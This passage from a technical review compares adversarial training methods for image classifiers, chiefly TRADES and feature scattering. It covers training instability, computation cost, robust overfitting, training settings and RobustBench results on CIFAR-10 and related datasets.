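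A higher β made instability much rarer, which is harder to explain. If the KL term causes the instability, giving it more weight might be expected to increase it. A strong penalty may keep the loss smooth enough for the inner attack to keep finding harmful perturbations. With a weak penalty, the network may drift into uneven regions where the attack fails. The counts are consistent with this explanation but don't test it.

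### Self-healing and the noise remedy

Some unstable runs recovered without intervention, which Li and colleagues call self-healing. In one run, FOSC fell to almost zero and accuracy on the clean training images dipped slightly during pass 142, and the gradient shrank in the next pass. They suggest that a difficult batch caused an unusually large change in the weights, which moved the network out of the region where gradients were misleading.

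As a remedy, they try to trigger this recovery deliberately. After each pass, they calculate FOSC on a set of validation images. If it is above a chosen threshold, they add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten of about 195 batches in the next pass. They also reject any version of the network with FOSC above the threshold. This adds little computation because validation already generates the perturbed images used to calculate FOSC.

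They repeated the unstable runs with the same seeds and this remedy, and compared the averages:

| Type of run | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.42% | 24.40% | 20.09% | 4.31 |
| Unstable | 54.24% | 27.63% | 12.92% | 14.71 |
| Unstable seeds with the remedy | 52.90% | 24.50% | 19.99% | 4.51 |

The remedy restored almost all of the lost robustness, but clean accuracy was about half a point lower than in regular runs. The table doesn't show how much of the recovery came from the noise and how much from rejecting networks with a high FOSC. In the one run that Li and colleagues plotted in detail, FOSC returned to normal after they added noise, so the noise probably accounts for some of the recovery.

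Adversarial weight perturbation, a more established technique, did not work as a substitute. It trains the network to withstand small changes to its weights as well as to its inputs, which usually makes the loss smoother. But at β = 3, all ten runs with it were unstable, compared with seven without it. Li and colleagues suspect that it flattens the loss overall but leaves small uneven areas.

### How the two failures differ

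Li and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't fully trust unmodified TRADES as a baseline for any task with more than two classes. That warning is reasonable for CIFAR-100 with a low β, but their own counts support it much less for CIFAR-10 or for β = 6. They also stress that TRADES resembles adversarial logit pairing, which is a good reason to test each TRADES network but doesn't suggest that the method will fail.

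With TRADES, the same settings can produce a sound network or a masked one depending on the run, and a different seed, a higher β or the noise remedy can prevent the problem. The overestimate in feature scattering appears to come from the training recipe itself. Zhang and Wang's networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN all showed warning signs, and methods with similar recipes had similar falls, so there is little reason to expect another seed to help.

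The two failures also need different tests. Square Attack revealed the weakness of the unstable TRADES network but left the feature-scattering network at 59.1% accuracy, while a gradient attack with fixed targets lowered the feature-scattering network to 37.3%. A researcher who added only one of these attacks to PGD could catch one failure and miss much of the other. AutoAttack includes both attacks, but its result applies only to the network tested. A good score for the released TRADES network therefore doesn't guarantee a good score for one that someone else trains, even with the same code and settings.

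## How much computation does each defence need?

Feature scattering's inner attack takes one step on each batch, whereas the TRADES attack takes ten. Training with feature scattering therefore requires less computation, though not ten times less. Other methods that require little computation have produced more robust networks.

### Counting passes

Most of the computation in training comes from running the network forward to compute the logits and backward to compute the gradient. A pass here means one forward and one backward run on a batch. Ordinary training needs one pass per batch, and each step of an inner attack adds another. The training step in TRADES counts as two passes because its loss covers both the clean and the perturbed images.

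The next table gives these counts multiplied by the number of epochs (passes through the training set). The totals are calculated from the published settings for CIFAR-10, not measured. The first two rows use the schedules of Zhang and Wang's baselines.

| Training method | Passes for the inner attack | Passes for the training step | Total per batch | Epochs | Total × epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
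| Ordinary training | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Plain adversarial training, 7 steps | 7 | 1 | 8 | 100 | 800 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 10 | 2 | 12 | 100 | 1,200 |
| Feature scattering, 1 step | 1 | 1 | 2 | 200 | 400 |

The TRADES count fits a remark by Zhang and colleagues that adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

The table leaves out the transport solver. It also leaves out one forward run on the clean images, which both methods need before their attack can start. A backward run takes roughly twice as long as a forward run, so this extra run adds about a third of a full forward-and-backward pass per batch. Including it raises the totals to about 1,230 passes for TRADES and 470 for feature scattering.

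TRADES also uses a larger network. Its WRN-34-10 has 15 residual blocks, while feature scattering's WRN-28-10 has 12, so each TRADES pass takes about a quarter more computation. In total, TRADES needs the equivalent of about 1,540 passes through the WRN-28-10, compared with 470 for feature scattering.

Feature scattering needs less computation per batch than TRADES, but it trains for twice as many epochs, which halves that advantage. Zhang and Wang lowered the learning rate after epochs 60 and 90 in both schedules, so the feature-scattering networks spent 110 epochs at the lowest rate. They found that this long final stage helped, possibly because scattering makes the training images more varied. The total for TRADES may be too high. According to the code page *robust overfitting*, the published TRADES results rely on stopping before convergence, because robust test error rises significantly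 if training continues.

### What the code adds

The released feature-scattering code does more computation than the algorithm requires. For every batch, *attack_methods.py* copies the whole network and runs the clean images through the copy three times, although the attack uses only the third result. This brings the total to about three passes per batch, or 600 over the full schedule.

The code also calculates gradients for the copy's weights during the attack and then discards them. An attack needs only the pixel gradients. Torchattacks computes only those in its version of the TRADES attack, which can save up to a third of the computation in each step. Torchattacks also computes the clean prediction just once. Recomputing it at all ten steps would add about three passes per batch.

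With these variations, a full TRADES run takes roughly two to four times as much computation as a full feature-scattering run. The ratio of training times could fall outside this range because feature scattering uses batches of 60 images instead of 128, or 834 batches per epoch instead of 391, and small batches often leave a graphics processor (GPU) partly idle. Measuring the ratio would require timed runs on the same hardware, which neither paper's main text reports.

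A NeurIPS reviewer of Zhang and Wang's paper objected that feature scattering needs more computation than plain adversarial training for the same number of inner steps. This is correct, because feature scattering also runs the solver and a clean forward pass. But the experiments used one inner step for feature scattering and seven for plain adversarial training, so feature scattering needed much less computation per batch.

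### The solver and the batch size

The transport solver works on a table with one entry for each pairing of a clean image with a perturbed one in the batch. Doubling the batch size therefore quadruples the computation in each round of the Sinkhorn algorithm but only doubles the network's computation per batch. Since an epoch then has half as many batches, the solver's computation per epoch doubles and the network's stays the same.

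At the published batch size of 60, the solver adds little computation. Scaling the table's rows and columns 100 times takes about 720,000 multiplications, while one forward pass of a WRN-28-10 on the same batch takes roughly 300 billion. The solver's share of the running time is larger than its share of the multiplications, because its rounds must run one after another and each is too small to use a GPU fully.

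Memory would become a problem in much larger batches. If a batch contained all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the table would have 2.5 billion entries and fill about 10 gigabytes. *FlashSinkhorn* (2026) describes a solver that never stores the full table. It calculates the costs in small blocks as it needs them, which also reduces slow transfers to and from the GPU's main memory. Feature scattering would gain little from it, since Zhang and Wang saw no improvement in accuracy beyond 60 images per batch.

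### Free and fast adversarial training

Two other methods reduce the computation needed for plain adversarial training. One of them, "free" adversarial training, uses a single backward pass to compute the gradients for both the weights and the pixels, then updates the network and the perturbation together. It repeats this several times on each batch, starting from the latest perturbation, and trains for fewer epochs to compensate. For example, 12 epochs with eight repeats take about as much computation as 96 epochs of ordinary training. The disadvantages are that the network sees the same images several times in a row and that each perturbation was computed for weights that have since changed.

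Fast adversarial training, a one-step FGSM method that Eric Wong and colleagues published in 2020, needs two passes per batch. Feature scattering also needs two, plus a clean forward run and a solver. Wong and colleagues reported that their method reached 45% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 in 6 minutes, compared with 10 hours for earlier work on free training. Much of that difference came from lower-precision arithmetic and a learning-rate schedule that needs fewer epochs, both of which also speed up other methods.

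Croce and Hein (2020), in *AutoAttack*, their public list of results, include a network for each method:

| Training method | Network | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | ResNet-18 | 83.34% | 46.06% | 43.21% |
| Free | WRN-34-10 | 86.11% | 46.19% | 41.47% |
| Feature scattering | WRN-28-10 | 89.98% | 60.6% | 36.64% |

The fast network was 6.6 points more robust than the feature-scattering network, even though it is a ResNet-18, which needs only about a tenth of the computation per image. Feature scattering's low computation is therefore not a reason to choose it for robustness. It was 6.6 points more accurate on clean images, however, so it may still suit someone who cares mainly about clean accuracy.

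The extra computation in TRADES seems to improve robustness. Its CIFAR-10 network was almost ten points more robust than the one from fast training, though also much larger. The gap was similar on MNIST with perturbations of up to 0.3, where Croce and Hein measured 92.81% for TRADES and 82.93% for fast training. TRADES used 40 inner steps there, or 42 passes per batch.

A more direct comparison would give TRADES the same computation as feature scattering, a total of 400 forward-backward passes per training example. That would be enough for 33 epochs with ten inner steps, or 100 epochs with two.

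### Catastrophic overfitting

A network trained with a single-step attack can suddenly lose its robustness to other attacks. Within about an epoch, accuracy under PGD may drop from over 40% to almost zero, while accuracy under the single-step attack rises sharply. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting.

Suppose a one-pixel image has the value 100 and the true label "dark", and the perturbation budget is 8. The network wrongly outputs "light" between 103 and 105 but is correct everywhere else. If the gradient points upwards, a single step of 8 moves the pixel to 108, where the output is correct and the loss is low, so training on that image does little to correct the error. PGD with steps of 2 would move the pixel to 102 and then to 104, which is an adversarial example.

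Tramèr and colleagues had already described how single-step training can produce such a curved loss. The collapse is dangerous in practice because it happens quickly and the training loss looks excellent when it does.

There are several ways to prevent it:

- **A random start.** If the pixel in the example starts at 96, a step of 8 reaches 104 and exposes the error. Wong and colleagues combined a random start with a step of 10/255, slightly more than the budget of 8/255. With a step of 16/255, training still collapsed.
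- **Early stopping.** The trainer regularly runs a short PGD attack on a few training images. If accuracy drops sharply, training stops and the trainer keeps the last network from before the drop.
- **Gradient alignment.** Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion proposed a penalty in 2020 for cases where the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby have different directions. This discourages the curvature that misleads a single step. It is more reliable than a random start at large budgets, but the penalty needs extra computation, which uses up part of the saving.

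Feature scattering's single step could fail in the same way. The released network's accuracy under AutoAttack shows that it has not collapsed completely, but other training runs might, so anyone training a new network should monitor it with a multi-step attack.

### Faster versions of TRADES

Shortening the TRADES attack to one step would reduce the number of passes from 12 to three. But the starting noise largely determines the direction of the first step, and only later steps can follow a more useful gradient. TRADES may therefore lose more from a one-step attack than plain adversarial training does, unless it also uses a larger random start.

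Zhang and colleagues write that free adversarial training and a method called You Only Propagate Once (YOPO) can solve the TRADES optimization problem with almost no more computation than ordinary training, but they give no measurements.

YOPO, which Dinghuai Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, saves computation because a perturbation enters the network only through its first layer. It makes one full pass and stores the gradient at that layer's output. It then takes several steps on the pixels, using only the first layer and the stored gradient. Five full passes with three steps each give 15 steps and take little more computation than the five passes alone. The stored gradient becomes less accurate as the pixels change, so YOPO has to recompute it with another full pass.

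Dinghuai Zhang and colleagues reported that YOPO reached accuracy comparable to PGD training in a fifth to a quarter of the GPU time. If the comparison is with ten-step PGD, which takes 11 passes per batch, YOPO still needs two to three times the GPU time of ordinary training. Croce and Hein retrained a WRN-34-10 with YOPO and measured 44.83% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly above the 44.04% of plain adversarial training. This network used the ordinary adversarial loss, so the result doesn't show how much robustness TRADES would keep with YOPO.

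*Friendly Adversarial Training* stops its inner attack on each image soon after the network misclassifies it, so it saves steps only on images that don't need them all. The code counts backward passes to track the computation used. If half of the images in a batch needed two steps and the rest needed ten, the average would be six, and a TRADES version would need eight passes per batch instead of 12. The saving should shrink as training progresses, because a more robust network withstands the attack on more images, and those images still take every step.

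Croce and Hein list a WRN-34-10 trained with an attack that stops early at 84.52% clean accuracy and 53.51% under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. The released TRADES network has almost the same clean accuracy and reached 53.08% under AutoAttack with a slightly smaller budget of 0.031. Stopping the training attack early therefore doesn't have to reduce robustness.

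## How much of TRADES's advantage remains when training is matched too?

The released TRADES network leads the original plain adversarial training network by 9.0 points under AutoAttack. Both are WRN-34-10s, but different teams trained them, with different code and settings. When researchers used both methods to train the same network architecture with the same main settings, TRADES led by only 0.3 to 2.2 points, and its clean accuracy was lower.

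### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, accuracy on new images usually improves or holds steady however long training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that longer adversarial training can instead reduce accuracy on attacked test images. When they repeated plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, accuracy on test images under a ten-step PGD attack peaked at 56.8% soon after they first lowered the learning rate, at epoch 100. By the end of training it had fallen to 48.6%, even though the loss on attacked training images was still going down.

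Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. It lowered robust accuracy by 6.6 points on SVHN, 6.7 on CIFAR-100 and 22.8 on ImageNet, where they used a perturbation budget of 4/255. Wider networks were more robust, but they overfitted too.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means testing the network on held-out images during training and keeping the version that does best. Holding out 1,000 training images was enough. With a ResNet-18, the version chosen this way had a robust accuracy of 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the best version from the whole run.

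TRADES overfits as well. When Rice and colleagues ran the released TRADES code to the end of a longer schedule, robust accuracy fell from a peak of 55.9% to 49.4%. They also found that plain adversarial training, stopped early, reached 57.7% accuracy under the 20-step attack from the TRADES paper, compared with 56.6% for the published TRADES result. They concluded that early stopping could match the gains from almost every recent improvement on plain adversarial training.

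The results are similar under AutoAttack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard built on that test, lists a plain network from Rice and colleagues at 53.42% robust accuracy and the released TRADES network at 53.08%. But the plain network is a WRN-34-20, which is twice as wide as the TRADES network and has about four times as many weights, so early stopping may not be the only reason it does as well.

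### Weight decay, starting noise and batch normalisation

Early stopping can't be the whole explanation, because the released TRADES code already uses it. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, point out that this code lowers the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops at epoch 76, although the TRADES paper specifies 100 epochs. They also noticed that Rice and colleagues' plain network was more robust than the original one even without early stopping. They therefore compared the two codebases and found three further differences:

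| Setting | TRADES code | Rice and colleagues' code |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |
| Starting noise for the inner attack | Gaussian | Uniform across the whole budget |
| Batch normalisation during the inner attack | Evaluation mode | Training mode |

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step, which helps keep the weights small. Batch normalisation layers rescale the signals inside a network using a mean and a variance. In training mode they calculate both from the current batch, and in evaluation mode they use running averages from earlier batches. If the inner attack runs in training mode, the intermediate images from each attack step also enter those averages, which the network uses at test time.

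Pang and colleagues estimate that such differences can change robust accuracy by about 5 points. Weight decay had by far the largest effect in their tests. These are their results for plain adversarial training on a WRN-34-10, using the version of each network with the best PGD accuracy:

| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
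| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed, so it gave no reason to prefer one value over another. Robust overfitting began sooner with less weight decay. But a weight decay of 0.0005 still gave the best robustness when Pang and colleagues lowered the learning rate before overfitting set in, so delaying overfitting isn't its only benefit. Switching batch normalisation to evaluation mode raised clean accuracy by 1.3 points and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.3. Their tables don't isolate the effect of the starting noise.

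The best network in this table is 8.2 points more robust than the original plain network, which has the same architecture. It is within half a point of the 52.54% that Ma and colleagues measured for the released TRADES network at a budget of 8/255. Better training, with no change to the objective, therefore brought plain adversarial training almost level with the released TRADES network.

### The same settings for both methods

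TRADES also benefits from more weight decay, so a fair comparison uses the higher weight decay for both networks. The next table shows results from Pang and colleagues at a budget of 8/255. The first column gives the network, the weight decay and the batch normalisation mode during the inner attack.

| Network and settings | Clean, plain | Clean, TRADES | AutoAttack, plain | AutoAttack, TRADES | TRADES lead in points |
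|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 0.0005, evaluation | 83.48% | 81.45% | 48.75% | 49.06% | 0.3 |
| WRN-34-10, 0.0002, training | 86.14% | 84.50% | 48.72% | 50.94% | 2.2 |
| WRN-34-10, 0.0005, training | 86.07% | 84.04% | 52.19% | 53.83% | 1.6 |
| WRN-34-10, 0.0005, evaluation | 87.38% | 85.48% | 51.93% | 53.80% | 1.9 |
| WRN-34-20, 0.0005, evaluation | 87.62% | 86.43% | 53.14% | 54.39% | 1.3 |

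TRADES is more robust in every row, but its clean accuracy is 1.2 to 2.0 points lower. With the better weight decay, its robustness lead on the WRN-34-10 is about a fifth of the nine-point gap between the released networks.

The lead on the wide networks is probably not due to chance. When Pang and colleagues trained the TRADES WRN-34-10 with five different seeds, its accuracy under AutoAttack had a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The 0.3-point difference on the ResNet-18 is harder to trust. They also built on each method's own released code, so training may still differ slightly, for example in the starting noise.

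These results help explain why Rice and colleagues found no advantage for TRADES. They trained their plain networks with a weight decay of 0.0005, while the TRADES code used 0.0002.

### The loss and the inner attack

TRADES changes both the inner attack and the training loss of plain adversarial training. Gowal, Qin and colleagues tested these changes separately in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020). They trained WRN-28-10s in one codebase with early stopping, with and without 500,000 extra unlabelled images. They measured robustness by combining Auto-PGD with an attack that targets each wrong class. This combination gave nearly the same results as AutoAttack on two published networks.

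| Inner attack raises | Training loss | Clean | Robust | Clean, extra images | Robust, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Plain | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| KL divergence | Plain | 88.21% | 48.53% | 91.86% | 56.89% |
| Cross-entropy | TRADES | 83.01% | 52.76% | 89.12% | 58.98% |
| KL divergence | TRADES | 82.74% | 51.91% | 88.36% | 59.45% |

TRADES as published, in the last row, is 1.1 points more robust than plain adversarial training without the extra images and 1.0 points more robust with them. Plain adversarial training varied by about 0.2 points over ten runs, so the difference is small but real.

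The gain comes from the training loss. With either inner attack, the TRADES loss gives higher robust accuracy than the plain loss. Switching the plain loss to the KL attack lowers robust accuracy by 2.3 points when training uses no extra images, possibly because the KL attack can move an image towards a more confident correct answer, as in the earlier one-pixel example. Training on such an image with its true label teaches the network little about resisting attacks.

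The simplest revision of TRADES combines its loss with the cross-entropy attack. This raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points without extra images but lowered it by 0.5 points with them. Li and colleagues later used the same change to prevent unstable TRADES runs on CIFAR-100, so it may be worth making for stability even where it doesn't raise accuracy.

Two other changes to plain adversarial training each had about as large an effect as TRADES. One was weight averaging, which means testing the network with a running average of its weights from training. It raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points without extra images and by 0.7 with them.

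The other was a larger budget for the inner attack. When Gowal and colleagues trained with perturbations of up to 9.6/255 and still tested at 8/255, plain adversarial training reached 51.81% robust accuracy, compared with 51.91% for TRADES. Its clean accuracy was 83.60%, about a point higher than TRADES's. A larger training budget, like a higher β, tends to favour robustness over clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 alone, the remaining advantage of TRADES may therefore reflect a different balance between the two rather than a better objective. With the extra images, TRADES kept a lead of 0.7 points in robust accuracy, though its clean accuracy was a point lower.

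MART, the successor to TRADES that concentrates on misclassified images, also lost its advantage in this setup. The MART paper had reported a lead of about two percentage points over TRADES under PGD-20. Without extra images, Gowal and colleagues found robust accuracy of 51.93% for MART and 51.91% for TRADES. With extra images, MART reached 58.25% and TRADES 59.45%. One large MART network had an accuracy of 71.08% under PGD-20 but only 60.63% under their stronger attacks.

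### TRADES in larger training runs

The most robust CIFAR-10 networks of the following years nevertheless used the TRADES loss. Gowal and colleagues chose it for their final networks, along with weight averaging, a smoother activation function and a much larger WRN-70-16. The next gains came from images made by generative models. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* used 100 million of them, and later teams used better generators and still larger networks:

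| Source | Network | Additional images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | None | 85.29% | 57.20% |
| Gowal and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 500,000 unlabelled | 91.10% | 65.88% |
| *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) | WRN-70-16 | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* | WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
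| Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* | WRN-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The last network is 20.6 points more robust than the released TRADES network. All of these networks used the TRADES loss, so the loss can't explain why the later ones did better, and their results don't show that another loss would have done worse. Gowal and colleagues compared losses on the smaller WRN-28-10 before choosing one. The main experiments in the 2023 and 2024 papers use TRADES with β = 5 and don't compare it with plain adversarial training with the same network size and data.

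Wang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind MART, made their images with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. For CIFAR-10 they used an already published model, whose training had involved no outside images. With enough generated images, robust overfitting disappeared. The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for WRN-28-10s trained for 400 epochs, first for the best version found during training and then for the final one:

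| Generated images | Best version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Each epoch used the same number of images, so adding generated images didn't make training longer. Early stopping improved results by 9.1 points without generated images, but gave no improvement with half a million of them. This supports the view that robust overfitting comes largely from having too few training images.

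The weight β mattered less with generated images than in Zhang and colleagues' original tests. With a million generated images, raising β from 2 to 5 increased accuracy under AutoAttack from 62.32% to 63.35% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.46% to 91.12%. Raising it to 8 slightly reduced both. In Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-18 tests, going from 2 to 5 raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.5. The networks and attacks differ, but one would expect a smaller effect if lack of data causes part of the conflict between accuracy and robustness.

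Wang and colleagues also trained WRN-28-10s with TRADES on SVHN and CIFAR-100, where direct comparisons with feature scattering under AutoAttack are missing. Using 50 million generated images, these models reached 64.01% on SVHN and 38.83% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. Zhang and Wang's own CW-100 attack had reduced their feature-scattering WRN-28-10s to 50.8% and 30.6%, which are upper bounds on those models' robustness. Clean accuracy with TRADES was within 1.4 points of feature scattering's. Much of the robustness lead may come from the generated images. For SVHN, Wang and colleagues also list an earlier WRN-28-10 trained without them, which reached 56.83% under AutoAttack and 92.87% on clean images. Its robust accuracy is at least six points higher than the feature-scattering model's, but its clean accuracy is 3.3 points lower.

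### How far more data and larger networks can go

Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of networks to predict how robustness depends on their size and on the amount and quality of generated data. For ideal data, one of their formulas has the form

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{p}} + \frac{B}{D^{q}} + E$$

Here L is the TRADES loss on attacked test images, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training images. A, B, E, p and q are constants fitted to the results. Increasing N and D shrinks the first two terms but leaves E unchanged, so the formula implies a ceiling on robust accuracy, which Bartoldson and colleagues put at about 90%. They estimate that reaching it would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with somewhat more than 10²¹ for their best network.

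Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then tried to label the 2,629 attacked images that the team's best network misclassified. The team judged 727 of these images to be invalid because they no longer clearly showed their original class. If people could correctly label all the attacked images that the network classified correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%.

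Three colleagues are a very small sample, but the result casts doubt on the benchmark's assumption that a budget of 8/255 is too small to change what an image shows. Attacks on a highly robust network sometimes appear to do so within that budget. This doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues' finding that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are far apart, because an attacked image can look ambiguous, or even like another class, without being close to any particular photograph of that class.

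### Revising the KL penalty

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* proposes replacing the KL divergence in TRADES with squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities before and after an attack. If an attack changes the prediction from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the squared error is 0.3² + 0.3², or 0.18, and the KL divergence is 0.226. The measures differ more when a confident prediction reverses. A change from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.01 and 0.99 gives a squared error of 1.92, close to its maximum of 2, while the KL divergence is 4.50 and has no maximum.

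The squared error also puts less pressure on the network to lower its confidence on clean images. With β = 4, lowering the clean prediction from 0.9 to 0.7 while the perturbed prediction stays at 0.6 reduces the loss by 0.57 under the KL penalty and by 0.39 under the squared error.

The published comparison uses WRN-70-16s with a million generated images:

| Dataset | Penalty | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
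|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | KL divergence | 800 | 86.94% | 63.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | Squared error, β = 3 | 400 | 89.01% | 63.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | Squared error, β = 4 | 400 | 88.57% | 63.74% |
| CIFAR-100 | KL divergence | 800 | 60.46% | 33.49% |
| CIFAR-100 | Squared error, β = 3 | 400 | 65.56% | 33.05% |
| CIFAR-100 | Squared error, β = 4 | 400 | 63.99% | 33.65% |

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) concludes that the squared error with a fairly small β significantly improves clean accuracy at similar robustness. The gains are largest on CIFAR-100, and they came with half as many epochs. But the choice of β may account for part of the gains, since lowering β also raises clean accuracy with the KL penalty. The CIFAR-10 baseline may also be weak, since RobustBench lists another WRN-70-16 trained with a million generated images at 88.54% clean and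 64.20% robust accuracy. The squared error does not clearly improve on that network's accuracy.

*Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024) is a more recent revision of TRADES. Its WRN-28-10, trained with 20 million generated images, has a clean accuracy of 92.16% and a robust accuracy of 67.73% on RobustBench. Wang and colleagues' TRADES network, with the same architecture and number of generated images, has 92.44% and 67.31%. The revision therefore gained 0.4 points of robust accuracy and lost 0.3 points of clean accuracy, much smaller changes than those from more data or a larger network.

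### RobustBench and transport-based defences

In April 2026, these were the five highest CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench for a budget of 8/255, together with the older methods compared here:

| Rank | Method | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bartoldson and colleagues, WRN-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2 | MeanSparse, added to the network above | 93.60% | 73.10% |
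| 3 | Bartoldson and colleagues, WRN-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| 4 | Robust Principles, a modified WRN-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 5 | Wang and colleagues, WRN-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 65 | Plain adversarial training, Rice and colleagues | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| 67 | TRADES, released network | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 79 | Plain adversarial training, original network | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 88 | Feature scattering | 89.98% | 36.64% |

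At least four of the top five networks on the list started from TRADES training, and the newest entries date from 2024. AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. The second-placed network uses MeanSparse, which adds an operation to a trained network, and it scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. An attack that used a smoother substitute for that operation when calculating gradients lowered the figure to 73.10%.

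The leaderboard has no clear example of a defence based on optimal transport that remained robust under AutoAttack. Feature scattering is 88th of 99 entries. Adversarial interpolation training, which also perturbs images in relation to other training images, is 89th with 36.45% robust accuracy. No higher entry has "optimal transport" in its title. This is only weak evidence against using optimal transport, because a method can use it without naming it in the title, and successful defences may be missing from the list.

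Feature scattering was also not trained with the better settings in these comparisons. According to Pang and colleagues, its code used a weight decay of 0.0002 and trained for all 200 epochs without early stopping. Raising weight decay to 0.0005 added 3.5 points under AutoAttack for plain adversarial training on a WRN-34-10, but only 1.1 for fast adversarial training, which, like feature scattering, uses a one-step inner attack. Early stopping could matter more, since it added 9.1 points for TRADES in Wang and colleagues' tests without generated images.

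If feature scattering gained the full 3.5 and 9.1 points, it would reach about 49%. This estimate is generous because more weight decay also delays overfitting, so the two gains would partly overlap. Even 49% is slightly below the 50.8% that Gowal and colleagues measured for plain adversarial training on the same type of network. Better training could therefore close much of feature scattering's 16-point gap to TRADES, but probably wouldn't restore the lead that Zhang and Wang reported.
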